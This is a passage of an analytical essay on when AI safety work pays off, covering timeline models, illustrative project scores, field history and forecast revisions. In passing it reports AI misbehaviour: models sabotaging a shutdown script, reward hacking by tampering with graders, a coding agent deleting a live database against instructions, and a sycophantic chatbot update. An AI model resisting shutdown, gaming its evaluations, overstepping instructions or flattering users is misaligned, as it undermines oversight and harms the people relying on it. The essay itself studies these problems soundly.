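Because of these effects, and because he assumed that most of the AI risk was 25 to 35 years away, Ord advised putting more effort into direction and capacity over the next decade and into object-level research after that. He wanted people to move each kind of work to the period in which it has a comparative advantage. Career advice would then depend on when someone entered the field. A newcomer in the first years might help build the movement, a later one might accumulate money or influence, and an even later one might specialise in technical research.

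He thought it quite plausible that labour spent on growth or on finding a better direction could produce ten times as much value, though he doesn't say exactly what he is comparing it with. If the comparison is with research done later, an hour spent on growth in 2014 would have been worth more than a hundred hours of specific research that year, because that research had less than a tenth of its later value. He called for quantitative models to improve on such figures, but they show that he thought the order of the work mattered a great deal.

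The decade Ord set aside for building capacity ended in 2024, so even someone who still accepted his original forecast would now be moving towards object-level research. According to Wiblin, Ord still thinks AGI could easily be more than a decade away, but a decade is a much shorter wait than he assumed in his paper.

### Research that shouldn't wait

Ord made exceptions for some early research, which he valued for its effect on course setting, self-improvement or growth. People may need to study a risk in detail to learn whether it is credible and which parts deserve attention. Early papers can also give a subject enough academic standing to attract mainstream researchers, who then do far more work than the original group could. And a movement that stays abstract for too long will struggle to raise money or keep its members.

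A commenter on the EA Forum's copy of the Global Priorities Project paper wanted to go further. The commenter argued that groups attract people who want to do what the group already does, whether that is interesting research or talking about research. Concrete work also teaches things that theorising would not. The commenter compared it to agile software development, in which programmers try something, see how it works and then decide what to do next, instead of starting with a grand plan. The commenter also saw a risk that the movement would disband or its members lose interest before the time came to do the research.

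The commenter then acknowledged that the paper already made some of these points, but maintained that early research also has direct value, because somebody eventually has to do it. If early research is only a way to recruit and learn, the foundation should choose the projects that recruit and teach best, even if nobody ever uses the results. But if the results may be needed, it should also consider whether they will be right and ready in time.

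Ord later accepted one reason of this second kind, based on diminishing returns and a growing field. In a postscript to the version on the Future of Humanity Institute's website, Ord calls it a "major additional reason" for early object-level work and credits it to Cotton-Barratt. Another commenter had raised a similar point in 2014, and someone replied that people who solve the easy problems first leave only harder ones for everyone else, so the effects should cancel.

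The reply would be correct if everyone knew the arrival date, because the field would then have done one more unit of work by that date regardless of who did the easy part. But the date is uncertain, and work planned for later never happens if AI arrives first. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI arrives early, when the field has done 100 units of work, and a 90% chance that it arrives late, when the field has done 1,000. If the value of an extra unit is inversely proportional to the total, we can set it at 10 in the early case and 1 in the late case. A unit done now counts in both cases and has an expected value of 1.9, while a unit planned for after the early date counts only in the late case and has an expected value of 0.9.

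This result holds even if nearsightedness cuts the value of research done now to a tenth when AI arrives late, but leaves it fully relevant when AI arrives early. The research's expected value falls to 1.09, still slightly more than 0.9, and almost all of that comes from the one-in-ten chance of an early arrival. So even if the foundation largely agrees with Ord, it should do some object-level research now, choosing work that would be useful soon.

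In January 2026 the EA Forum featured the Global Priorities Project essay again, and the editor who chose it asked whether the community had divided its resources well in the decade since. One respondent said the community lacked the talent and power needed for big problems, and that people had repeatedly drained energy and resources from projects that were good at producing growth. The same respondent was reluctant to be very confident, because the decade had also been a marked success. Another admitted that their answer rested largely on a belief that people with short AI timelines had too much influence on the discussion. A few replies on a forum for people already in the movement can't establish whether Ord's advice was right, or even whether anyone followed it.

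### Three projects, with 30 years to go and with 5

Suppose the foundation can pay for one of three projects. The first is a doctoral programme that would train researchers, who would graduate after five years. The second would take a year to build a test of whether today's language models deceive the people overseeing them. The third would try to develop a theory of what goals a very capable AI could safely pursue, whatever its design, and would probably take about 15 years.

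The table scores them using the earlier formula without *m*, which treats each problem as equally neglected. All the numbers are illustrative. A value of 1 represents one finished, fully relevant piece of safety work. The programme's growth score rises by 0.08 for each year its graduates can work before AI arrives.

| Project | Years to go | Chance of being ready (*p*) | Relevance (*r*) | Growth (*g*) | Value (*p* × *r* + *g*) |
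|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral programme | 30 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 2.10 |
| Theory of safe goals | 30 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.52 |
| Test for current models | 30 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Test for current models | 5 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.80 |
| Doctoral programme | 5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Theory of safe goals | 5 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

When the time left falls from 30 years to five, the test moves from last place to first, the doctoral programme from first to second, and the theory from second to last. With 30 years to go, the programme ranks first because its graduates have 25 years to work, and it would stay ahead even if growth were a quarter as large. With five years to go, its students graduate just as AI arrives, so only the research they did as students counts. The theory would be more relevant then, because its creators would know better what they were preparing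 for, but they have almost no chance of finishing it. Even if they were certain to finish, the theory would score 0.65, which is less than the test's score.

With ten years to go, the programme's graduates would have five years to work, worth 0.4. If the test's relevance had also fallen to 0.4, the two projects would score about the same, and the choice would depend on how much a doctorate adds. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*, by a former doctoral student, points out that the degree takes three to seven years, often spent far from the most advanced models and from the people who know which problems are urgent. But it acknowledges that a doctorate gives students the freedom to have ideas, watch them fail and learn to judge them. *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* argues that the alternatives are usually much worse at training people to lead research, though it doesn't recommend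 a doctorate for most roles. A programme that trains future research leads could therefore deserve a higher growth score than one that trains engineers.

Lawsen (2023), in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, estimated how much an individual loses by delaying their work. At the time, a forecasting site gave a 9% chance that AGI, by the site's definition, had already arrived and a 41% chance that it was more than six years away. If work done after AGI arrives is worthless, a career that starts six years late keeps 41/91, or 45%, of its value, so a doctorate is worthwhile if it slightly more than doubles what the person can achieve. In practice the loss is smaller, since doctoral students do useful research before they graduate.

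Todd objected that this treats every year before arrival as equally valuable. He thought the AI safety community was probably growing by more than 40% a year and, if timelines were short, would still be growing by 10–20% when the danger came. A year of labour now could then be worth three to ten times as much as a year of labour a decade from now. Lawsen replied that people who work just before AGI will have a much better picture of what it looks like, and that experienced researchers may become more useful as more junior researchers join the field and need direction. He also noted that it is easier to leave a doctorate than to start one, so a student who starts now can still leave if AI seems likely to arrive sooner.

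## What early safety work has produced

Ord and Hanson both had to guess how much research on a distant technology would later prove useful. Several lines of safety research began before large language models became important, so some of those guesses can now be checked by looking at whether AI companies use the results.

### Research from before large language models

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, made the longest commitment to theory. From 2013 it concentrated on *agent foundations*, the mathematics of how an ideal reasoner should form beliefs and make choices. One problem it studied was how to build an agent that lets people switch it off.

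In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares and colleagues worked through proposals for setting an agent's rewards so that it would allow itself to be shut down, and found none that met all their requirements. An agent that expects 100 units of reward if it keeps running and none if someone shuts it down has a reason to disable its off switch. If its designers offer it 200 units for being shut down, it has a reason to press the switch itself. They could instead set the reward for shutdown at exactly what the agent would have earned by continuing, but then it would gain nothing by keeping the switch working or by putting one in any new system it builds.

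The problem has since appeared in practice. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that some OpenAI models had sabotaged a script meant to shut them down. But a large language model has no explicit list of payoffs for a designer to adjust, so the 2015 analysis describes the problem but doesn't give engineers a way to fix it.

In 2017 MIRI moved most of its effort to a more engineering-heavy programme and kept much of this research private. Soares wrote in 2020 that the programme had "largely failed". In its *Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI (2024) said policy and communications would probably take priority over research from then on. MIRI (2025) describes its more recent work as warning about the race to superintelligence.

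This seems to support Hanson, who expected most research done so far ahead to be wasted, but MIRI's explanation is partly about time. It thinks the field is very unlikely to make progress quickly enough, and when it polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median estimate was that AGI was nine years away. In the earlier formula, MIRI lowered its estimate of *p*, the chance that the work is ready in time. It also acknowledged that the whole field, including MIRI, had made little progress compared with what was needed.

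Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, dissented in a footnote to the update. She thought research was still MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and wanted more of it to support safety standards and regulation. A commenter argued that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence that the problem couldn't be solved in time. Many of the people interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) criticised MIRI for various reasons, but nobody from MIRI was available to give its side.

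Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues stayed closer to existing technology in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). They asked how machine-learning systems could cause accidents, and illustrated five problems with a cleaning robot:

- It might knock over a vase because going around it takes longer (*side effects*).
- It might cover a mess so that it no longer sees one (*reward hacking*).
- Its owner might be too busy to check most of its work (*scalable oversight*).
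- It might try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (*safe exploration*).
- It might use habits from an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous (*distributional shift*).

Reward hacking is the same kind of failure as the wireheading that Alexander described a year earlier. In June 2025 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reported that recent models had gotten high scores by tampering with the code that graded them. The program Alexander half-remembered had done the same thing. In July, side effects reappeared in a new form when a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a user's live database after he had told it to make no changes.

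Researchers no longer treat all five problems as separate subjects. In a recent count, a language model sorted 2,328 safety papers from three leading machine-learning conferences into 17 topics. Scalable oversight has 164 papers, but side effects and safe exploration are not separate topics, although some of that work may appear under other names. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network, was not one of the five problems but is the largest topic, with 657 papers. Agent foundations has 27 papers, just over 1% of the total, though conference counts miss the reports and blog posts where much of that work appears.

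### A method that reached every major chatbot

The clearest practical success is a training method that began with games and simulated robots. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, describes how to train a system to do things that people can recognise but can't easily define. A person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict these choices, and the system trains to get a high score from it. As the system improves, people compare new clips and the reward model learns from those too.

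If the reward model gives clips A and B total scores of $R_A$ and $R_B$, it predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A}+e^{R_B}}$$

A lead of one point means a predicted 73% chance that the person prefers A, and a lead of three points means 95%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit people's choices. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

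For a language model, people compare two answers instead of two clips. In 2022 OpenAI reported that its evaluators preferred answers from a model trained this way to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. ChatGPT, released later that year, used the same method, and other developers adopted it or close variants.

Google researchers published the transformer architecture in the same month as the 2017 paper, so Christiano and his colleagues could hardly have designed their method for it. The method worked on transformers anyway, which is a counterexample to the worry about nearsightedness. It carried over because it assumes only that people can compare a system's outputs and that the system can learn from a score. However, the research was on machine-learning systems that already worked, and Hanson never considered such research premature, as he did abstract speculation.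 The example therefore supports early work on existing technology better than it supports the philosophical research that Dai wanted.

The method is in use but may not be adequate, because it trains a model to give answers that people approve of, which may differ from answers that are true or safe. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and partly blamed a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This weakness becomes more serious as systems take on work that people can't easily check, which is why scalable oversight was on the 2016 list.

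### People, papers and money

Ord expected the early years to be most valuable for building up the field, and the field has grown. By one estimate, it went from about 400 full-time-equivalent workers in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025, or about 40% growth a year. The number of technical researchers doubled from 300 to 600, and the number of people in governance and other non-technical work increased fivefold, from 100 to 500.

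The conference count goes back further. It covers 55,794 accepted papers, which a language model classified from their titles and abstracts.

| Year | Safety papers | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (two of the three conferences) | 999 | 8.3% |

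About nine-tenths of these papers appeared in 2024 or later, after ChatGPT had made the technology familiar. This is roughly what Hanson would expect, since many researchers entered the field once they had systems to study. It also fits Cotton-Barratt's argument for working early, because a researcher who published in 2019 was one of very few.

Most of these newcomers don't belong to the early field. In 2019, five of the nine papers had a verified connection to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available text did, or 16%, and the share would still be small if the search had missed a tenth of such connections. The counts don't show whether the early groups made the subject respectable, as Ord hoped, or whether mainstream researchers would have come anyway when chatbots began to misbehave, which was one of the possibilities that worried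 him.

Money was scarce at first. According to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute each had an annual budget of about $1 million shortly after Elon Musk gave $10 million for research grants. In 2025 the foundation Open Philanthropy planned to spend roughly $40 million on technical safety grants in a single five-month round. The field still depends heavily on Open Philanthropy, which appears in the acknowledgments of 120 of the safety papers, compared with ten for the next philanthropic funder. MIRI also found it hard to raise money from a wider public. It reports that its first fundraiser in six years, at the end of 2025, brought in about $3.4 million against a goal of $6 million, including $1.6 million in matching funds.

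AI governance had few specialists when Dafoe published a research agenda for it at the Future of Humanity Institute in 2018. This year's International Conference on Machine Learning, in Seoul, hosted its second workshop on technical AI governance, which covers topics such as how to verify that developers follow a rule. MIRI now has a team in this field. The team's paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances and keep current, safe applications available.

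Some early safety work had influence through its ideas. Will MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, attended seminars in 2012 and 2013 for Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He told 80,000 Hours that he found them frustrating and "pie-in-the-sky", and expected them to have little effect. He now says he was wrong, because the book has been enormously influential and most people who use its ideas don't know where they came from.

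MacAskill's testimony is useful because he changed his mind. However, he gives the book's influence as a reason for his own new research on preparing for AGI, so he has some stake in the lesson. He is also describing an effect on what people discuss, which is easier to see than an effect on the risk. Someone who thinks the book directed attention to the wrong dangers could still agree with him about its influence.

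### Szilárd's secret and the Asilomar conference

Efforts to prevent dangers from other technologies can be studied over a longer period, since their outcomes are known. In *The Asilomar Conference*, Katja Grace (2015) looked for past efforts with the features that make AI safety work seem unlikely to succeed. In such efforts, the danger is new and complicated to predict, few eminent scientists are worried, and the remedy has little use if the danger is not real. The people involved get little feedback on whether they are helping, and they begin at least 15 years before they expect the danger to arrive.

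The physicist Leó Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and patented it in 1934, more than four years before the discovery of nuclear fission and 11 years before the first bomb. The British War Office declined to keep the patent secret, but the Admiralty agreed to in 1936. In *Examples of early action on risks* (2016), AI Impacts considers this a reasonably good match for early work on AI risk, because other scientists took little interest for at least five years and Szilárd may well have expected the danger to be 15 years away.

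The patent achieved very little. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises Grace's separate study of Szilárd, the patent neither kept the technology secret nor brought it to the military's attention, and it isn't clear which Szilárd intended. He had more success after the discovery of fission in late 1938, when he and his colleagues persuaded many physicists and journal editors to withhold sensitive results. That effort largely ended when the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused to suppress a paper on the neutrons that fission releases. The paper's publication led several powers to start weapons programmes. Grace thinks Szilárd probably slowed the German project, although this may have mattered little because Germany fell far behind for other reasons.

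Szilárd achieved more when the bomb was about six years away than when it was 11 years away. By 1939 he could point to an experiment that other physicists accepted. This supports Hanson's advice to wait for something concrete, but by then Szilárd had been thinking about chain reactions for more than five years. Someone who first considered them in 1939 might have reacted more slowly.

The 1975 Asilomar conference went much better for its organisers, but they weren't acting far in advance. In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues joined DNA from a virus that can cause cancer to DNA from *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. After another scientist objected, Berg decided not to put the combined DNA into living bacteria. A much easier technique appeared in 1973. In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists to pause several kinds of experiment, and everyone complied. The conference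 ended the pause seven months later with safety guidelines, which the US National Institutes of Health made a condition of funding and companies followed voluntarily.

David Baltimore, one of the organisers of Asilomar, told Grace that participants spent little time on dangers more than five years away, because what was already possible kept them busy. He knew of nobody who had foreseen the new technique, and Grace found no sign that anyone had prepared for it years in advance. Asilomar is therefore an example of a quick response that worked without much earlier research. The field was small, leading scientists supported the pause, and many of them feared that the government would regulate them if they did nothing.

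The conference's effect on safety is harder to judge, because the feared dangers turned out to be almost non-existent. The guidelines improved general laboratory practice, but the weakened bacteria that scientists developed to contain the experiments were hardier than they had believed. Grace also points out that the value of containment depends on how dangerous the organism is. If organisms escape once a month, procedures that halve the rate prevent half of the harm from a mild stomach illness, but if a single escape would destroy civilisation, they delay that by only about a month.

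We can't infer from either case how often early action works. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found only six examples that somewhat resemble AI development, including Szilárd's and Asilomar. People study these cases because they became famous, and Grace notes that the main actions at Asilomar may look effective partly because she chose them afterwards for their importance. A physicist who spent the 1930s preparing for a weapon that never worked would be unlikely to appear in the sample. Even the effects of these two cases on their own fields are estimates, because we can't observe what would have happened without Szilárd in 1939 or the conference in 1975.

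### Did safety work speed up AI?

Early work could also have made the problem worse by bringing advanced AI closer. In its first years, MIRI aimed to speed up the development of advanced AI because its founders assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky changed the organisation's direction around 2003 after concluding that this assumption was wrong.

In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind to get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman offered no evidence and was writing about a prominent critic of companies like his, but he knew why he had helped to found OpenAI. If he is right, warnings meant to reduce the risk from powerful AI led some people to help build it.

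Learning from human preferences is a more direct example, because it helped turn language models into products that millions of people wanted to use. ChatGPT's success then drew far more money into AI. Christiano has defended the research by arguing that developers would soon have found other ways to make models useful, and that researchers needed a basic method before they could work on harder alignment problems. His first argument is plausible, since Google researchers showed in 2021 that a language model could learn to follow instructions from written examples, without human comparisons. Learning from preferences may therefore have brought chatbots forward by months rather than many years, though nobody can measure the difference.

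Releasing ChatGPT earlier gave companies a market sooner, but it also alerted governments to AI risk sooner. MIRI credits developments such as ChatGPT's release with making policymakers and the public more willing to discuss extinction risk, which was one of its reasons for turning to policy.

Historians of the atomic bomb disagree in a similar way. *Are you really in a race?* argues that scientists urged the United States to build a bomb, and then joined the project, because they wrongly believed they were racing Germany, and that this may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade. Grace found that the 1939 letter from Szilárd and Albert Einstein to President Roosevelt led to a government committee, but that the committee doesn't appear to have caused the later acceleration. Both could be right, since the scientists did much more than write a letter. The decade claim holds only if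 the United States would not have made such an effort without them.

Even a small acceleration in AI means losing a considerable amount of safety work. With 1,100 people in the field, one lost month is about 92 researcher-years, nearly as much as the 100 researcher-years that the imaginary foundation in the opening example spreads over ten years. A safety method that also makes models easier to sell therefore has to be worth more than the preparation time it removes, and each lost month means more lost work as the field grows.

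## Planning when the arrival date is uncertain

A lost month of preparation matters more if AI arrives in three years than if it arrives in thirty, because fewer months remain to do the work. Cotton-Barratt built his 2015 paper on this difference, comparing safety work aimed at roughly human-level AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at its arrival in the 50 years after that. Almost everyone at the time thought the later period was much more likely, and he asked whether that was reason enough to concentrate on it.

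### Two models

The argument starts from ignorance about how hard the problem is. Suppose that making AI safe could take anywhere from 10 to 10,000 researcher-years, and that the true figure is as likely to lie between 10 and 100 as between 100 and 1,000 or between 1,000 and 10,000. If *a* is the lowest possible figure and *b* the highest, the chance that *x* researcher-years are enough is roughly

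$$P(x)=\frac{\ln(x/a)}{\ln(b/a)}\qquad (a\le x\le b)$$

Going from 100 researcher-years to 200 raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points, and so does going from 1,000 to 2,000. The second step takes ten times as much work, so each researcher-year in it adds a tenth as much to the chance of success. If *x* is the amount of work already done, the value of an extra unit is a constant divided by *x*. The constant depends on how many orders of magnitude the difficulty might span, and Cotton-Barratt left it out of his simple models because it rarely matters much. If one problem's difficulty spans six orders of magnitude and another's spans three, the constants differ only by a factor of two.

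Call the problem of early AI *S*, for soon, and the problem of late AI *L*. For either problem *X*, the models use these quantities (the letters don't match those in the earlier formula, where *r* meant relevance):

- *p*(*X*) is the probability that people will face problem *X*.
- *m*(*X*) is the chance that one more unit of work on *X* solves it.
- *v*(*X*) is the expected value of that unit, which equals *p*(*X*) × *m*(*X*).
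- *n*(*X*) is how relevant a unit of work done now is to *X*.
- *r*(*X*) is all the relevant work that people will have done on *X* by the time they need a solution.
- *h*(*X*) is the work that people have already done on *X*.

The 1/*x* rule makes *m*(*X*) proportional to *n*(*X*)/*r*(*X*). Dividing the value of work on early AI by the value of work on late AI gives the first model:

$$\frac{v(S)}{v(L)}=\frac{p(S)}{p(L)}\times\frac{n(S)}{n(L)}\times\frac{r(L)}{r(S)}$$

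A result above 1 favours work on early AI. If late AI would receive ten times as much work in total, the last term is 10, which can outweigh a low probability of early arrival.

This model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much other people do later. Ord's case for movement-building depends on the opposite assumption, so Cotton-Barratt made a second model in which work attracts more work and the total on each problem grows exponentially. One more unit now raises the total on *X* by a fraction 1/*h*(*X*), and the total stays higher by that fraction from then on. Because success depends on the logarithm of the total, a 1% increase is worth the same whether people need the solution in 5 years or in 50. The final totals therefore drop out of the comparison:

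$$\frac{v(S)}{v(L)}=\frac{p(S)}{p(L)}\times\frac{h(L)}{h(S)}$$

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of each ratio from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute.

| Ratio | What it compares | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p*(*S*)/*p*(*L*) | Chance of early and late arrival | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| *n*(*S*)/*n*(*L*) | Relevance of work done now | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
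| *r*(*L*)/*r*(*S*) | Total work by the time of arrival | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| *h*(*L*)/*h*(*S*) | Work already done | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

With the medians, the first model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so work aimed at early AI is about three times as valuable as work aimed at late AI for its direct effect. The second model gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work aimed at late AI is about one and a half times as valuable for its effect on growth. Cotton-Barratt designed the models to err in opposite directions and thought the truth lay between them. He concluded that work for late AI is useful mainly because it attracts more people and attention, and that people should design it with that in mind.

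### How much the answer moves

His colleagues' estimates differed enough to reverse either result. In the first model, using the lowest estimate of every ratio gives 0.12, and using the highest gives 153. In the second model, the range is 0.17 to 17. These extremes exaggerate the disagreement, since perhaps nobody gave the lowest or highest estimate for every ratio.

Changing one ratio at a time is more informative. In the first model, only the resource ratio can reverse the result by itself. Work on early AI is the better choice if late AI would receive more than about three times as much work in total, and four of the five estimates were above that. If we keep the median probability and pair every estimate of relevance with every estimate of resources, 19 of the 25 pairs favour early AI. The second model is less one-sided than its median suggests. In that model, work on early AI is the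 better choice if late AI has already received more than 4.5 times as much work, and two of the five estimates were above that.

Cotton-Barratt said the models only weakly suggested more focus on early AI, and he warned that a different rate of diminishing returns could change the conclusion substantially. If an extra unit is worth 1/√*x* instead of 1/*x*, the tenfold difference in resources changes the value of an extra unit by a factor of only about 3.2. The first model's answer then falls from 3.3 to 1.04, which barely favors early AI. If returns didn't diminish at all, the answer would be 0.33, which clearly favors late AI.

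He also asked which mistake people would make without a model. They like problems that are close and concrete, which favours work on early AI, but they also hate to look silly. If someone correctly gives early AI a 1% chance, it usually won't come, and in hindsight the chance will seem to have been practically zero. It is hard to ask someone to spend twenty years on work that will probably look like a waste afterwards. He thought the fear of looking silly was probably stronger, so people who followed their inclinations would do too little to prepare for early AI. That may have been true in 2015, but today a researcher is unlikely to look silly for preparing for AI within 20 years.

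### The calculation with 2026 odds

Ord now gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years. As an illustration, let *S* mean arrival in that period and *L* any later arrival, which makes the ratio of their probabilities 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. With the 2015 medians for the other two terms, the first model gives 0.25 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.75. The result falls below 1, which reverses the conclusion, if late AI would receive less than about 2.7 times as much total work as early AI, or less than four times as much if work done now is equally relevant to both.

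Whether late AI will receive that much depends on how the field grows. Suppose early AI comes after five years and late AI after twelve, roughly at Ord's median. A field that stays the same size does 2.4 times as much work in twelve years as in five, which makes late AI a slightly higher priority for extra work. With growth of 3% a year, the two are about equal priorities. The ratio rises to 3.5 with 10% growth, and would be nearly 13 if the field kept up its recent growth of around 40% a year. Including work already done would lower these ratios, because it adds the same amount to both totals.

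The foundation can use the same assumptions to divide its 100 researcher-years. Suppose work on one case is useless in the other, and other people will add 100 researcher-years later if AI arrives late. Work on early AI should then get a fifth of the combined 200, which is 40. The foundation has to supply all 40, because the other people will start too late to help with early AI. If other people will add 400, a fifth of the total is 100, the foundation's entire budget. A one in five chance of early AI can therefore justify devoting much more than a fifth of today's effort to it, but only if other people will do a lot of work later.

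The models don't account for lead time. Cotton-Barratt's early period was 20 years long, so most projects could finish within it. The logarithmic rule also applies only above *a*, the smallest amount of work that could be enough. If making AI safe takes at least 500 researcher-years and people can do only 200 before AI arrives, one more researcher-year doesn't raise the chance of success. In that case the most useful work is whatever delays the arrival, because extra time lets people do the other 300.

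### Ord's case for broad timelines

In his March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that people should plan for the whole range of plausible dates instead of deciding whether timelines are short or long. Well-informed people disagree about the date, and anyone who gives a narrow forecast implies that nearly everyone who disagrees sees the evidence less clearly than they do.

Individual forecasters are also less certain than their reputations suggest. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, is known for early dates. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo considered 2028 the most likely single year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but gave only a 27% chance that it would exist by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years. Ord's distribution for transformative AI is wider still,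 with the middle 80% running from 3 years to 100.

Ord converts Kokotajlo's forecast into US presidential terms. It gives a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. The next term is the most likely, but a plan made only for that term would have about a two-in-three chance of being wrong.

Ord worries more about government ministers than about forecasters. He expects that many ministers, if told that experts don't know the date, would assume whichever plausible date suited them. In his interview with Wiblin, he compared planning under this uncertainty to running a town near a volcano that might erupt within a year or not for ten years. The town needs an evacuation plan now, because a year is too short to build earthworks that would divert the lava. It should also start on the earthworks now, so that it doesn't waste the extra time if the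 eruption comes late.

Ord thinks the uncertainty about the arrival date will probably last until the events are upon us, when only the crudest responses will still be possible. Ministers who wait for the experts to agree would therefore be choosing to rely on those responses.

Ord's alternative is to hedge by putting somewhat more effort into preparing for early arrival than its probability alone would justify, while keeping some projects that take five years or more. This resembles Cotton-Barratt's portfolio of separate efforts for early and late AI, though Ord worries more than Cotton-Barratt did that specialists will neglect late arrival.

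Ord gives the example of writing another book after *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk. He thought there was no time, but a one in five chance of being too late would still leave the new book 80% of its expected value. Writing it would therefore be better than work that pays off immediately if the book, finished in time, would achieve more than 1.25 times as much. Ord guesses that when someone's best option before allowing for AI takes five to ten years, it is still the best about half the time after they allow for it. He adds that direct work on AI safety has a further advantage now because so few people do it, and that this can matter more than the risk of finishing late.

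Toby Ord has seen long projects succeed. Giving What We Can, which he and William MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage people to donate much of their income, had more than 10,000 members 17 years later. Successes like this show how much a slow project can achieve, but a fair estimate of how well slow projects do would also have to count the organisations that closed.

A late arrival would also change which plans make sense. By 2035 different companies may lead the field, the United States will have had at least one change of president, and high unemployment may have made AI a much bigger political issue. Ord therefore advises people to be less enthusiastic about plans that depend on today's companies and politicians, and to avoid making claims that would discredit them if AI took longer. He told Wiblin that trying to build a European alternative to American AI is pointless if transformative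 AI is two years away, but could be the most important project of all if it is ten years away.

One commenter on the forum copy of *Broad Timelines* accepted a broad distribution but still thought most people should focus on early arrival. The commenter gave full automation of AI research a 25% chance within two and a half years and 50% within five. With those odds, a five-year project has to be twice as good as a quick one. The commenter also argued that an early arrival would be more dangerous and that people can plan better for a world that resembles today's. The commenter's last argument was that work aimed at early AI usually remains useful if AI is late, while work aimed at late AI is less often useful if AI is early. This argument matters most for the foundation because, if early work carries over, the foundation loses little when AI is late, and the assumption that each kind of work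 is useless in the other case is too pessimistic.

A different commenter disputed Ord's belief that AI specialists already hedge strongly against early arrival. The commenter thought specialists do too much research on making AI safe and too little to delay it, and that almost no reports on AI's other problems cover how anyone would solve them if AI came soon. The commenter favours a pause and so has a stake in the argument, but the complaint fits the case in which research can't reach *a* in time. In that case, hiring more researchers may be a poor hedge even if it is right to spend extra on the possibility that AI arrives early.

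### Forecasts that moved both ways

Kokotajlo's forecasts show how much a single respected forecaster's estimate can change. In April 2025 he and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates coding and then AI research during 2027. A co-author later explained that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. He moved it to 2028 before they finished, but changing the nearly complete draft would have been a lot of work. Many readers still took the title as a prediction.

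*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the group now expected less help from AI before that point. Malcolm Murray, an AI risk specialist quoted in HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), said that many people had also pushed their dates back over the year as they realised how uneven AI's performance was.

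Three months later the group's dates moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an *automated coder* from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of the update, another forecaster reported moving to slightly later dates over the same period, mostly because of further thought rather than new evidence.

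In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates slightly earlier and changed their method. They had been relying on METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task that an AI system can complete, but it was unclear what length would amount to an automated coder. They now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

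The biggest revision came in November. After four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR estimated on 5 November that AI progress there was about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a *superhuman AI researcher* would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development. They roughly define this as the point at which a company would rather keep its automated researchers and fire its human ones than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Before the report, Eli Lifland's median had been around 2030.

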